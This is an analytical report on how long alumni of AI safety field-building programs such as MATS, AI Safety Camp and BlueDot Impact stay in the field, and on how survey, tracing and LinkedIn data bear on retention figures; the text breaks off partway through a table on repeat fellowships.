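# How long alumni of AI safety programs stay in the field, and why they leave

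## What it means to stay in AI safety, and how staying is counted

AI safety work is research, policy or support work whose main aim is to reduce the risks from advanced AI. Some people in the field study what goes on inside trained models or test models for dangerous abilities, while others write policy, advise governments or keep the organisations running. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put the size of the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 of the 1,100 in technical work. The estimate is based on a list of organisations that its author acknowledges is incomplete, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

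Since 2018, volunteers and charities have set up courses, camps, fellowships and grant schemes to bring people into AI safety. These are field-building programs, and the people who have finished one are its alumni, whatever they did next. Organisers and funders judge the programs largely by how many alumni go on to work in the field. It is harder to determine how many are still there some years later.

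### The way in

People usually start with an introductory course. In the summer of 2021, EA Cambridge, a local group in the effective altruism movement (which tries to work out how to do the most good), ran one online for 168 participants. They met weekly for seven weeks in groups of about five with a facilitator, and did about two hours of reading before each session. They could then spend four weeks on their own project. Its successor, BlueDot Impact, now offers such courses free. According to its *About us* page, more than 10,000 people have taken them.

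The first AI Safety Camp brought five small teams to Gran Canaria for ten days in April 2018 to work on research problems they had chosen beforehand. Linda Linsefors, who started the camp, and her co-organisers called it an "on-ramp" and meant it for people who already accepted the case for AI safety work.

A fellowship pays someone to do research full time under a mentor for about three months. MATS, one such program, offered its summer 2026 fellows twelve weeks with a $15,000 stipend, housing and a computing budget. About 75% of its fellows continue into a funded extension of six to twelve months. After that, fellows move on to grants, which are often short, and some get jobs.

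Moving from a fellowship into a job is hard. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who described a shortage of senior people able to supervise juniors. Organisations therefore hire candidates who need little supervision, and they trust having worked with someone more than credentials or publications. Fellowships provide that experience, though some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could work independently or did well only under close guidance.

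Few people take the steps into AI safety in order. For example, one alumnus who answered a 2024 MATS survey did a project at AI Safety Camp and an introductory course on a neighbouring subject after the fellowship.

These programs are all too recent to have a ten-year retention rate. As of October 2026, the earliest camp alumni finished eight and a half years ago. The introductory course had its first round in January to March 2021, with ten leaders of local groups as participants. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a six-week pilot of what became MATS in late 2021, with one mentor. SPAR, a part-time mentorship program, had only reached its fifth round when Kairos, a new field-building organisation, took it over in 2024. Because the programs have grown, the typical alumnus finished even more recently. By BlueDot Impact's yearly figures, more than half of its 10,000 alumni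 took a course after 2024.

### One cohort of 100 people

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship on the same day and all go straight into safety work. Someone checks on each of them once a year. The numbers below are invented.

| Years since the program | Still in the field | Retention rate | Annual exit rate for the year just ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | – |
| 1 | 90 | 90% | 10 of 100 = 10% |
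| 2 | 72 | 72% | 18 of 90 = 20% |
| 3 | 63 | 63% | 9 of 72 = 12.5% |

The retention rate is the share of a cohort still in the field at a stated time. The time matters because this cohort's rate is 90% or 63% depending on when it is measured. A retention curve plots the cohort's rates against time. The annual exit rate is the share of people in the field at the start of a year who leave during that year. The 18 departures in the second year give an exit rate of 20%, because 90 people were still in the field when that year began.

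Yearly counts understate exits when people return to the field. If 72 alumni were in the field at the start of the third year, 14 left during it, and five who had left earlier came back, the count would fall to 63. That implies an exit rate of 12.5%, but the actual rate would be 14 of 72, or 19%. Calculating it requires tracking individuals from year to year.

The follow-up period is the time between the end of the program and the count, though researchers may have to choose which date counts as the end. If a MATS fellow takes a twelve-month extension, a count one year after the main program falls in the week their funding stops. EA Cambridge used a very short follow-up period, asking its 2021 participants for feedback within a few months of the course. The 83 who replied reported, on average, a 10% rise in the likelihood that they would pursue a career in AI safety. This measures intentions,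 since participants had almost no time to act on them or give up.

A pooled rate puts all alumni into one figure, however long ago they finished. If three cohorts of 100 follow the curve above and are counted on the same day, one, two and three years after finishing, 90, 72 and 63 people remain in the field. The pooled rate is 225 of 300, or 75%, which matches none of the cohorts' own rates. MATS reports that 80% of those who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. This is a pooled rate that combines people from the first cohort of 2021–22 with people who finished in 2024.

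The invented cohort also started with everyone in the field, an assumption that is reasonable for a fellowship but not for a course. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact* uses as its base the 342 people offered a place, whether or not they finished. BlueDot estimated from their applications that 18 of them (5%) already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 it searched for each person online, sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 (37%) were now working on AI safety roughly full time. The share rose because it mostly reflects people entering the field. The count doesn't distinguish someone who found a safety job in 2022 and quit in 2023 from someone who never applied for one.

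The 37% figure cannot be applied to later students either. If it held for 10,000 alumni, 3,700 would be in the field, more than three times the 2025 estimate for the whole field. Some of those alumni took biosecurity courses, and the estimate is rough, but neither fact explains so large a difference.

### Six people and three rules

So far we have assumed that an observer can tell who is in the field. Of six hypothetical alumni, one works on the safety team of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Another works at the same lab on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. The third is a PhD student whose topic is partly related to safety, the fourth is an independent researcher living on a four-month grant, the fifth is unemployed and applying for safety jobs, and the sixth has left for biosecurity,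 the prevention of dangerous outbreaks.

| Alumnus | Rule A: has a salaried job whose main aim is safety | Rule B: current work mainly aims at safety, however funded | Rule C: does some safety work, or is looking for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team at a frontier lab | in | in | in |
| Pretraining team at a frontier lab | out | out | out |
| PhD student, partly relevant topic | out | out | in |
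| Independent researcher, four-month grant | out | in | in |
| Unemployed applicant | out | out | in |
| Left for biosecurity | out | out | out |
| **Retention rate** | **17%** | **33%** | **67%** |

The retention rate for the same six people on the same day is 17% or 67%, depending on the counting rule. Rule B comes closest to the definition of safety work given at the start, but few studies give enough detail to apply it strictly, and real cases are less clear-cut than those in the table.

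Pretraining is capabilities work, meaning work whose main aim is to make AI systems more capable. In the 2024 MATS survey, where alumni categorized their own jobs, one who chose capabilities described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic". Another who chose capabilities was working on "AI safety-boosting startups" at an incubator. An outsider with only those descriptions might well have put both under safety. Tracing people online can instead miss safety work, because a job title may not show it. A third alumnus was about to join an alignment team at Anthropic as a "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't show which team its holder belongs to.

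PhD students and other academics may work on AI safety only part of the time. One respondent was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a thesis project, and another, a postdoctoral researcher, worked on unrelated topics and thought about alignment in their spare time. A count in full-time equivalents can include a fraction of a person, while a headcount has to include or exclude each person entirely.

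Whether an independent researcher counts as still in the field depends on when the count is taken. On the day of its count, MATS assumed they were, and included them in the 78% of respondents it reported as doing alignment work. Four months later, if no new grant arrives, the same person is the unemployed applicant in the next row. One respondent had been applying for safety posts for years and had found short grants too stressful to live on. Official labour statistics count a jobless person who is looking for work as part of the labour force. By that reasoning this alumnus has not left the field, but under rules A and B they left long ago.

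Biosecurity used to be an easy case. But MATS opened a biosecurity track for autumn 2026, which it describes as research where advanced AI meets catastrophic biological risk. MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* now lists it as one of seven tracks, along with technical research, governance, security and others. An alumnus who measures how much a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen would therefore count as still in the field. One who works on vaccines would not, though a friend might say that either had "left for biosecurity". If the sixth person does the chatbot work, rule C gives 83%, even though nobody has changed jobs.

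### Leaving a job, a field or a community

Job changes are the most visible kind of departure but the least informative. Among the alumni whom MATS profiles on its website, one worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, left to found an advocacy organisation called the Center for AI Policy, and is now at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI. He has changed employers twice while staying in safety work. Another went from a PhD at a Berkeley research centre on AI safety to a safety post at Anthropic. MATS picks whom to profile, so these careers don't show how common such moves are, but they do show that staff turnover at an organisation is a poor measure of exits from the field. A third person profiled, who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is harder to classify because they are still looking for technical safety work.

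People leave the field when their work no longer has safety as its main aim, and they leave the community when they drop out of the shared offices, events, online forums and friendships that surround the work. Either can happen without the other. A postdoctoral researcher for whom alignment is a spare-time interest has left the field, or perhaps never quite entered it, but still belongs to the community to some extent. A civil servant who writes AI rules but has not attended a meet-up in years has left the community but is still in the field. The distinction affects how to read the evidence, because the studies that followed people longest mostly recorded whether they stayed involved in the effective altruism community, whatever their job.

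Leaving the AI safety community and leaving the career are distinct but connected. One respondent to the 2024 MATS survey called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and doubted they would be as committed to the career without the people they had met at MATS. Someone in that position may well lose the community before changing careers.

### When leaving is a good outcome

Another respondent said the fellowship left them feeling that they did not belong in the AI safety community, then wondered whether that realisation was for the better. It may have been, since someone who learns within a year that the work does not suit them avoids several worse years and frees a place. If each senior researcher can guide only a few juniors, as the employers interviewed by MATS said, a badly matched junior who stays takes up time that another could use.

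Some departures help the field. The same interviews found that candidates for governance roles most often lacked direct experience of government. An alumnus who takes a general post in a ministry counts as having left under rule B, but may be more useful to AI policy five years later than one who stayed at a think tank. Frontier labs also want senior software engineers to build safety measures into their products, and engineers develop those skills over years in industry. An alumnus who leaves to gain them counts as a loss every year until they return, if they do. Many will not return, so a program would be wrong to treat every departure as training.

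Staying does not prove benefit either. One alumnus told MATS that the fellowship had probably moved them towards technical research, and gave a less than 70% chance that this was a change for the better.

A high retention rate may also reflect whom a program admits. AI Safety Camp took people who were already convinced, so many of them would probably have stayed whatever the camp did. Among participants in the course that BlueDot Impact traced, 105 more were in the field in 2024 than at the start. According to BlueDot, 85 of them had already said in their applications that they wanted a career in AI safety, and the course mainly helped them get there sooner. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in the field without the course. Selecting applicants only for retention would have favored the 85, even though the course changed their careers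 less.

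## The MATS alumni surveys

The best-known retention figure in AI safety comes from MATS, which says that about 80% of its alumni work in the field. A survey it ran in 2024 gave a similar figure, 78%, but for a different group of alumni. Only the 2024 figure comes with enough detail for outsiders to check it.

MATS originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. Ryan Kidd, who runs it, described its history in January 2026 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He was one of about five participants in the pilot, all of whom had been nominated from an introductory course. By summer 2023 MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors, and for summer 2026 it planned 120 places. Kidd estimated that it accepts 4% or 5% of the people who fill in its first application form.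 The median fellow is 27. About 15% of fellows already have a PhD, and about 20% have no undergraduate degree.

MATS fellows receive grants from a third party and are not employed by MATS. Some can return to a previous job or PhD. The rest need a new job or grant soon after the program ends, so a retention rate for MATS partly measures how many alumni found one.

### The survey of 2024

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. MATS asked about their job offers, publications, the connections they had made, and their current work. Of the 72, 49% (35 people) said they were "Working/interning on AI alignment/control" and 29% (21 people) said they were "Conducting alignment research independently", for a total of 78% (56 people).

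More than a third of those 56 were independent researchers, whose position is the least secure. In *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, Kidd wrote that scholars should ideally not have to write highly competitive grant applications so early in their careers. He wanted some of them to have one or two years "without 6-month grant timelines looming over them". Counting only people with a post at an organisation would give at most 49%, including interns.

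Other survey answers also suggest that many of the 56 were not settled. About 39 respondents (54%) had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% accepted an offer, so the survey recorded at most 25 accepted offers. Yet 35 people said they were working or interning on alignment or control, which leaves at least ten without a recorded offer. They may have been interns, founders or people who left the details blank. Several respondents had started organisations, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training.

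MATS also asked what support would help, and 39% of alumni said job recommendations. If all 72 answered, that is about 28 people. Only 16 respondents fell outside the 78% whom MATS counted as doing alignment work, so at least 12 of the 28 were in that 78%. Some of those 12 may have been content where they were.

It would also be wrong to count all 16 of the other respondents as having left, so the true share of respondents in the field could be somewhat above 78%. Both categories that make up the 78% refer to alignment, but this report defines safety work more broadly. One respondent planned to "continue to work on AI policy in the US government", which may well be safety work, but a policy official could reasonably have chosen neither category. PhD students may also have felt that neither category fit.

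### The 84 who did not answer

If 72 answers are 46% of the group, MATS surveyed about 156 people, and about 84 did not reply. MATS had evidence that 56 people were doing safety work. The retention rate for the whole group would be 36% (56 of 156) if all 84 non-respondents had left the field, and 90% (140 of 156) if none had. The survey alone cannot rule out any rate between these two. The table gives the rate under some intermediate assumptions.

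| Share of the 84 non-respondents still in the field | Non-respondents in the field | Retention rate for all 156 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 36% |
| 25% | 21 | 49% |
| 50% | 42 | 63% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 65 | 78% |
| 100% | 84 | 90% |

For 56 people out of 72, the standard 95% margin of error runs from about 67% to 86%, assuming the 72 were a random sample from a very large group. They were nearly half of a small group, which narrows the range to roughly 70% to 84%. But both ranges assume random sampling, and the 72 chose to answer, so the ranges make the result look much more certain than it is.

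Neither end of the range from 36% to 90% is realistic. The rate would be 90% only if everyone who ignored the survey were in the field, but more than a fifth of those who answered were not doing alignment work. It would be 36% only if none of the 84 people who didn't answer were still doing safety work a few months or years after winning a place on a selective research program. The rate is most likely somewhat below the 78% found among respondents, because people who had left the field had several reasons not to reply. The survey came from MATS itself and asked about alignment papers, job offers and other impactful outcomes, so someone who had taken a job at an ordinary software company would have had little to report. MATS can also reach people more easily when they still work in the same offices and go to the same events.

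The late replies are slight evidence for this. Survey researchers sometimes use people who answer late as a rough guide to people who never answer. Two alumni who first replied in September 2024, too late for the statistics, worked on AI capabilities, compared with only one of the 72 earlier respondents. MATS rightly warned against simply adding those two to the total, because several other alumni also replied late. Two people are also a very small sample.

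The 78% could also be too low, because researchers at busy labs may have had too much work to answer the survey. Some alumni who had drifted away from the field did answer, including one who felt out of place in the community and a postdoctoral researcher who worked on other subjects.

If between half and two-thirds of the non-respondents were still in the field, the rate for all 156 alumni was between 63% and 72%. That seems a more reasonable guess than 78%, although it depends on an assumption about people the survey has no data on. The rate also combines cohorts, and more than a third of the alumni, the 60 fellows from summer 2023, had finished less than a year before the survey.

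### How 78% became "80% of alumni"

When a reader of the 2024 analysis asked how many alumni worked at AI labs, MATS replied that the survey data was incomplete. It said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, which was usually public, and would share the results.

In the call for applications to its ninth program, which closed on 2 October 2025, MATS wrote that 80% of the alumni "who graduated before 2025" were working on AI safety or security. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, kept that cut-off date in an email advertising the summer 2026 program. Kidd left it out on the podcast in January 2026, when he said that 80% of all 446 fellows had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety. By mid-2026 the MATS homepage gave the total as over 527 and applied the 80% figure to "alumni" with no cut-off date.

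| Source | Group to which the 80% applies | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| MATS, call for the ninth program | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working on AI safety or security |
| Dhan | Alumni who graduated before 2025 | Working directly in AI safety or security |
| Kidd on The Cognitive Revolution | All 446 fellows | Permanent jobs in AI safety, including independent researchers on grants |
| MATS, homepage | Alumni, with no cut-off | Working in AI alignment, transparency and security |

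The 446 presumably include the 98 researchers from the summer 2025 program, which leaves at most about 350 people who graduated before 2025. Eighty percent is therefore at most about 280 people with the cut-off and 357 without it. MATS also reported that 75 of the 98 were going straight into the funded extension, and they were probably still on it when Kidd spoke. A figure that includes them partly counts people MATS itself was supporting. The 2025 version is better to quote because its cut-off means everyone had finished the main program at least eight months before the call went out.

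Kidd also said that the count of 446 excludes another two or three hundred people who took only training programs that MATS had helped to run. Excluding them is reasonable, since they never did the research fellowship, but if "MATS alumni" meant everyone MATS has trained, the denominator would be about 50% larger.

The 80% in "permanent jobs" included some independent researchers living on grants, which are not permanent. Kidd acknowledged this but did not say how many there were. If independent researchers made up the same share of people in the field as in the 2024 survey, the 80% would be about 50% in posts at organisations and 30% on grants. That share may well have fallen since the survey, because the organisations that hire have grown.

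He put the share of alumni employed in some capacity at about 98%, which implies that about 18% had work MATS did not count as safety and 2% had no work. MATS does not say what the 18% do, or how it classified alumni who do safety work part-time. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reported that about five months after the extension, 61% of a small group were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. That group's rate could be 61% or 83%, depending on whether the 22% count.

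MATS has not said whether the 80% comes from a survey or from tracing people's records. Tracing seems more likely, because MATS said in 2024 that it was doing this, and it gives the 80% for a whole group without a response rate. If so, the figure avoids the 2024 survey's biggest weakness, nonresponse, because people who ignore emails usually still have a public profile. But tracing could wrongly count someone as in the field if their last grant ran out in spring and their profile still called them an independent alignment researcher in autumn. MATS has not published the date of the count, the rules for borderline jobs, or the number of alumni it could not find.

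If the 80% is a full count, it narrows the range left open by the 2024 survey. At most 350 people graduated before 2025, so at most about 70 of them were outside the field in 2025. Even if all 70 came from the first four programs, 86 of those programs' 156 graduates, or 55%, would still have been in it. The true rate was probably higher, since some of the later graduates must have left too. This rules out the bottom of the range, 36%, but not a rate in the 60s or 70s. The calculation works only if MATS looked for everyone, including the people who had not answered its survey, and if the 446 include the summer 2025 fellows.

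The figures of 78% in 2024 and 80% in 2025 do not show that hardly anyone leaves, because the later group includes people who finished in 2024 and MATS had widened the definition from alignment and control to safety and security. If the share from the first four programs had fallen by 10 percentage points in that time, newer graduates could have hidden the drop. The homepage figure is even harder to interpret, because it stayed at exactly 80% while the total grew from 446 to more than 527. The share may have stayed the same, or MATS may have reused the old number without a new count.

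In his collected comments, Kidd promised longer-term data in the "next alumni impact evaluation". As of October 2026, MATS does not appear to have published that evaluation, and it has not broken down the 80% figure by cohort. Without that information, nobody outside MATS can draw a retention curve for its alumni or calculate an annual exit rate.

### The 2025 survey

A newer survey has a breakdown by cohort, but the breakdown has problems. An unsigned analysis of MATS data, apparently written by someone involved in selecting fellows, describes an alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. The survey had 123 respondents, and a table groups 106 of them by the latest program they attended.

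The table lists 83% to 100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation, and 101 of 106 people (95%) overall. The written summary gives this share as "50–80%+", although every cohort in the table is above 80%. The summary and the table also differ on how alumni thought MATS had helped them. In the table, better research or technical skills have the most mentions (32), followed by a stronger résumé (30) and professional connections (24), but the summary ranks skills below the other two.

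Another column, which puts 50% to 100% of each cohort at a frontier lab, is hard to believe. That is about 86 of the 106 people, so most respondents would have to work at a frontier lab and an AI safety organisation at once. A safety team at Anthropic could perhaps count as both. But the table also puts all 18 people in the newest cohort at frontier labs, when they had only just reached the extension of the summer 2025 program. A mistake in sorting the answers seems the most likely explanation. Until MATS publishes a corrected version, none of these percentages should serve as a retention rate for any cohort.

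The respondent counts are probably more reliable than the percentages, and they suggest that the survey could not have settled much anyway. If MATS sent it to all of the roughly 450 people who had been fellows by then, about 27% answered, well below the 46% who did in 2024. Only 17 respondents are missing from the table, apparently because their last program came before summer 2023. About 96 people took part in those early programs, based on the 156 alumni surveyed in 2024 and the 60 fellows of summer 2023, so fewer than one in five of the people who had been out longest replied. Of the 106 respondents in the table, 33 came from the summer 2025 program, which had ended only weeks or months earlier.

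The analysis describes its sample as "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats its results as an upper bound on the impact of MATS. The same reasoning applies less strongly to the 2024 survey, since more people answered it.

The 80% seems more likely to come from tracing alumni than from the new survey, because the table's 95% does not match it and a survey would not give a count of the "200+" alumni whom MATS placed at named organisations and others like them. The survey could still be the source, since MATS was collecting answers at about the time it published the figure. In that case, the 80% would be based on at most about 60 respondents who had graduated before 2025, out of as many as 350 such alumni.

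### The people MATS selects

Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it describes people who were already well on their way into the field before MATS counted them. In a comment on an outside evaluation of field-building, Kidd wrote that producing a researcher takes a long time, "with a high drop-out rate", and gave this as a reason MATS puts more weight on speeding up people already heading for the field than on persuading new people to enter it. He added that many of the applicants MATS turns down are already proficient researchers or engineers, and some have worked on AI safety before.

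Someone who takes an introductory course, tries a project and loses interest may never apply to MATS, and about one in twenty applicants gets in. Much of the dropping out that Kidd described therefore happens before people join the group that the 80% figure covers.

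## AI Safety Camp: tracing participants through their publications

Researchers can also look up a program's alumni in public records, which avoids most of the non-response that weakened the 2024 MATS survey. But these records show what people once did more reliably than what they do now.

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024, combines a survey with a search of public records. By then the camp had changed from a ten-day event on Gran Canaria to part-time online team projects lasting about three months.

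The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment for $10,000. Arb disclosed that its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, were camp alumni with friends in the community. Sam Holton investigated independently, but both directors and the two organisers could comment before publication. Arb's example of a typical researcher produced by the camp is Leech, who co-founded Arb and was then doing a PhD in AI at Bristol. The organisers also needed money, and the day after the assessment went online they posted an appeal called *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*.

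### Twenty-four answers

Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 of 249 people (about 10%) responded. Of those 24, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. Arb did not separate the two, so some of the 17 may have worked on AI safety only as a side project.

Eight respondents had already begun moving into the field before the camp and used it to help with the move. Four said the camp was pivotal in starting their alignment work, although the assessment gives this number as five in another passage.

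One respondent had left the field "for various reasons", the only departure in the published data on the camp. Another still hoped to enter it. With 17 people in the field and one who had left, the departure rate is 6%, but this figure is unreliable because respondents had finished the camp anywhere from a few months to more than five years earlier, and people who have left are probably less likely to answer. The share of all participants in the field could have been anywhere from 7%, if no nonrespondents were in it, to 97%, if all of them were.

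### Tracing 101 people

Because the survey could be biased, Arb also researched the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which ran between 2020 and 2022. These camps were old enough for later research to have appeared, and all three took place online, which made them easier to compare.

Sixty-seven of the 101 had written something about AI or AI safety, including posts on LessWrong. Of those, 48 had a publication on either subject. Arb gives this as 48.5%, but 48 of 101 is 47.5%, so either the count should be 49 or the percentage is wrong.

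Holton then tried to estimate how many people the camp had brought into the field. He found 21 participants who had no publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting the camp project and any work that followed from it. Removing those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight whose careers plausibly changed direction after the camp.

| Result | People covered | What Arb counted | Period |
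|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 24 (71%) | Survey respondents from all camps | Work or side projects in AI safety | When they answered |
| 67 of 101 (66%) | Camps 4 to 6 | Any written work on AI or AI safety | Any time |
| 48 of 101 (48%) | Camps 4 to 6 | A publication on AI or AI safety | Any time |
| 21 of 101 (21%) | Camps 4 to 6 | A first publication after the camp, on a different project | Any time after the camp |
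| 8 of 101 (8%) | Camps 4 to 6 | The same, without earlier research experience | Any time after the camp |

The survey's 71% is close to the traced 66%, but neither figure confirms the other because they measure different things. The 71% describes what a small, self-selected group was doing when Arb asked, while the 66% describes whether people had ever written anything on a wider subject. Someone who wrote one LessWrong post about their camp project in 2021 and then became an accountant could be in the 66% but not the 71%, and an operations manager at a safety organisation who has never written a post could be only in the 71%. The two figures could therefore differ even if Arb had surveyed and traced the same people.

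None of the traced figures is a retention rate, but they give a rough range for how many of the 101 published on AI or AI safety at least once after the camp, on something that did not grow out of it. The 21 new authors did. The other 27 of the 48 people with a publication had either published before the camp or published nothing apart from their camp project and its follow-ups. Some of them surely continued to publish, so the total is between 21 and 48.

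The conflict of interest probably affected these counts less than it could have affected which figure Holton led with. He could have led with 21%, which he called the optimistic reading, but he preferred 8%. He estimated that future camps would turn 5–10% of participants into safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. At a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for 100 participants, he put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per researcher. This calculation doesn't account for how long each recruit stays, although in a later comment Holton assumed ten years of research from each.

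### What a publication record misses

Arb counted papers because the value of safety research is very hard to judge, and it is often unclear whether a piece of work helps safety or capabilities. Counting is simpler, but it puts many people in the wrong group. The six alumni below are invented.

| Alumnus | Doing safety work now? | Has a publication on AI or AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a safety nonprofit | Yes | Yes |
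| Adviser on AI rules in a ministry | Yes | No |
| Operations manager at a fellowship | Yes | No |
| Safety engineer at a frontier lab that keeps the work private | Yes | No |
| PhD student using AI to read medical scans | No | Yes |
| Web developer who published one safety paper in 2021 | No | Yes |
| **Share counted** | **67%** | **50%** |

The two rates are only 17 percentage points apart, but the publication record is correct for just one person, the researcher at the nonprofit. The errors for the other five partly cancel out. In real data, nobody can tell how far such errors cancel without knowing what each person does now.

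Participants who publish and then leave the field are the biggest problem for measuring retention through publications. Anyone who has published once stays in the count, so the share with publications can rise over time but never fall. If Arb repeated its search today with the same rules, it would again find at least 67 people with written work, even if all of them had since left the field (unless some had deleted their posts). Someone who moved from safety to pretraining could even add to their total by publishing a capabilities paper.

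Arb could have reduced this problem by using the dates on the papers. The share of participants who published in each year after the camp would give something closer to a retention curve, although it would lag behind their actual work. A paper can appear a year or more after its author stopped working on it, and a new recruit may take as long to publish a first paper. The sixth camp took place in 2022, so its participants had only about a year and a half to publish before Arb's report came out.

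Looking up a person's current position works better for people who don't write papers, but the record can soon be out of date, as with MATS alumni on grants. One camp alumnus described his path in the comments on Arb's assessment. After leaving his job, he spent four months working on his camp project and learning the necessary skills while taking an introductory course. He then attended two stages of MATS and worked as an independent researcher for about a year. In January 2024 he had about eight and a half months of funding left, so his record would have needed checking again by that autumn.

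He is also an alumnus of at least three programs. Kidd confirmed in the same discussion that other researchers had gone through the camp before MATS. Adding up the number of alumni each program reports in the field would therefore count some people two or three times.

The 34 traced participants without any written work are the hardest to interpret. Some may work in policy or operations, others may have tried safety research and given up, and others may never have started. Publication records can't be used to determine whether people who didn't move into the field had lost interest or had missed out on funding at a critical moment, which Arb listed among its questions for future research.

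### Camps that differ

In a comment on Arb's assessment, Jan Kulveit argued that the camps should not be evaluated as one program because their format, leadership and participants had differed so much. Holton agreed that this was a concern. The early camps met in person, and he thought they probably attracted people who were already more interested in AI safety, because the subject was more obscure then. He therefore trusted the tracing of the fourth to sixth camps more than the survey.

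Leech added that, as he remembered it, the 2018 camp admitted about 80% of applicants, which was only possible because so few of them were not serious about the subject. He considered social encouragement the camp's main benefit to him, and thought it would work far better in person than online.

The objection is mostly a problem for the survey, whose 24 answers came from all the camps combined. Restricting the tracing to three online camps deals with much of it, but leaves out participants in the first three camps, who finished longest ago and would be the most informative about long-term retention.

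Selection also affects the online camps. Charlie Steiner talked to participants and noted in *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp* (2022) that they were already becoming more involved in AI safety, which made it hard to tell what the camp had added.

### The missing second report

Linsefors, the camp's founder, said in January 2024 that Arb would publish a second report, which would include what people who had attended several programs thought each had contributed. It does not seem to have appeared. LessWrong's *AI Safety Camp* page lists posts up to November 2025, and none is that report or another follow-up of the 101 people.

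When AI Safety Camp raised money for its eleventh edition in December 2024, the organisers told donors that alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organisations. Only 29 posts on the accompanying list of employers are labelled as jobs, so the 43 probably includes some of the internships, scholarships, contracts or founders also listed. The organisers said these were just the positions they knew about, and did not say how many different people had held them.

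Arb had quoted an earlier version of this list. The newer version adds posts at several organisations, including Timaeus and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. It keeps every post from the earlier one, including one job, four scholars and two interns at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in April 2024. It also keeps the interns at other organisations, though internships normally end within months. Like a publication record, the list grows when someone arrives but does not shrink when they leave. The list includes a job at OpenAI, although the organisers wrote that they considered positions there net negative.

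Even less information is available on the newest camps. AI Safety Camp (2025) reported that some projects in its tenth edition, held from January to April 2025, had helped participants move into full-time safety work, but did not say how many. Publications would be a worse guide to this group than to the people Arb traced. One team spent three months handing out flyers in San Francisco about the dangers of AI, and another worked on expanding Pause AI. A single interpretability project lists 23 team members, so one paper could give most of them a publication.

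The eleventh camp ended in April 2026, too recently to say much about retention. A fundraiser for the twelfth again cited the program's record of enabling careers but gave no figures. In a comment on the fundraiser, a participant credited the camp with encouraging his move out of a US government career that had included AI governance. AI Safety Camp could reasonably count him as a recruit, but under a broad definition of safety work, he may already have been in the field.

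The ninth camp ended in April 2024, so its 130 participants have now been out for about two and a half years, longer than the sixth camp's participants had been when Arb looked them up. Nobody has published a trace of the ninth camp's participants. Tracing people from the later camps would not be especially hard, since the organisers publish team members' names alongside their projects.

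## Nine fellowships and 647 alumni: how many move from one temporary post to another

MATS and Arb each followed the alumni of a single program. In the summer of 2025, Christopher Clay studied the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* he concluded that about 80% were still working in AI safety. He also counted how many had done more than one fellowship, which helps interpret the 80%, because someone who moves from one three-month post to another is still in the field but doesn't have a permanent job.

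Clay picked fellowships he considered late-stage, meaning he thought fellows could go directly into a job. Besides MATS, he included GovAI, ERA, Pivotal, Talos, Apart, PIBBSS, Tarbell and IAPS. Most train researchers in technical subjects or AI governance. Talos prepares people for work on AI policy in the European Union, and Tarbell trains journalists to cover AI.

### How Clay decided who was still in the field

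The dataset includes only people who listed a fellowship on LinkedIn. It covers 218 MATS fellows, about half of the 446 MATS had by the end of 2025. People who have left the field have less reason to list a fellowship, so the 80% figure is probably somewhat too high.

Clay used AI tools to extract the data and then judged whether each person worked in AI safety. When a reader asked how he had defined this, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit". He described the result as directional and said he had produced it very quickly.

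The lack of a definition matters most for fellowships that don't train researchers. A Tarbell alumnus who reports on AI for a newspaper might or might not count as doing safety work, and the same is true of a Talos alumnus who handles general technology policy in Brussels. Tarbell and Talos account for 83 profiles, and classifying half of them differently would move the overall share by about six percentage points.

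Clay's profiles also include people who were still on a fellowship when he collected them, and he does not say whether he excluded them when he calculated that 80% work in AI safety. If 100 of the 647 were current fellows and he counted them all as working in AI safety, the share among the rest would be about 76%.

Clay found it encouraging that the average fellowship matched MATS, which also reports 80%. But a third of his profiles are MATS alumni, and neither he nor MATS has published a rule for classifying borderline jobs, so the agreement is weak evidence. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high, and Clay agreed that it would be surprising if all nine fellowships kept as large a share of their alumni as MATS.

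Clay left open what share of alumni still work in AI safety one, two or three years after a fellowship. He thought this could be worked out from the dataset and called the steps straightforward. LinkedIn users usually give dates for each job, so the profiles may contain enough to draw a retention curve for each fellowship. Clay shares the raw data only on request because it contains personal information, and nobody seems to have published the calculation.

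### Who did another fellowship

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
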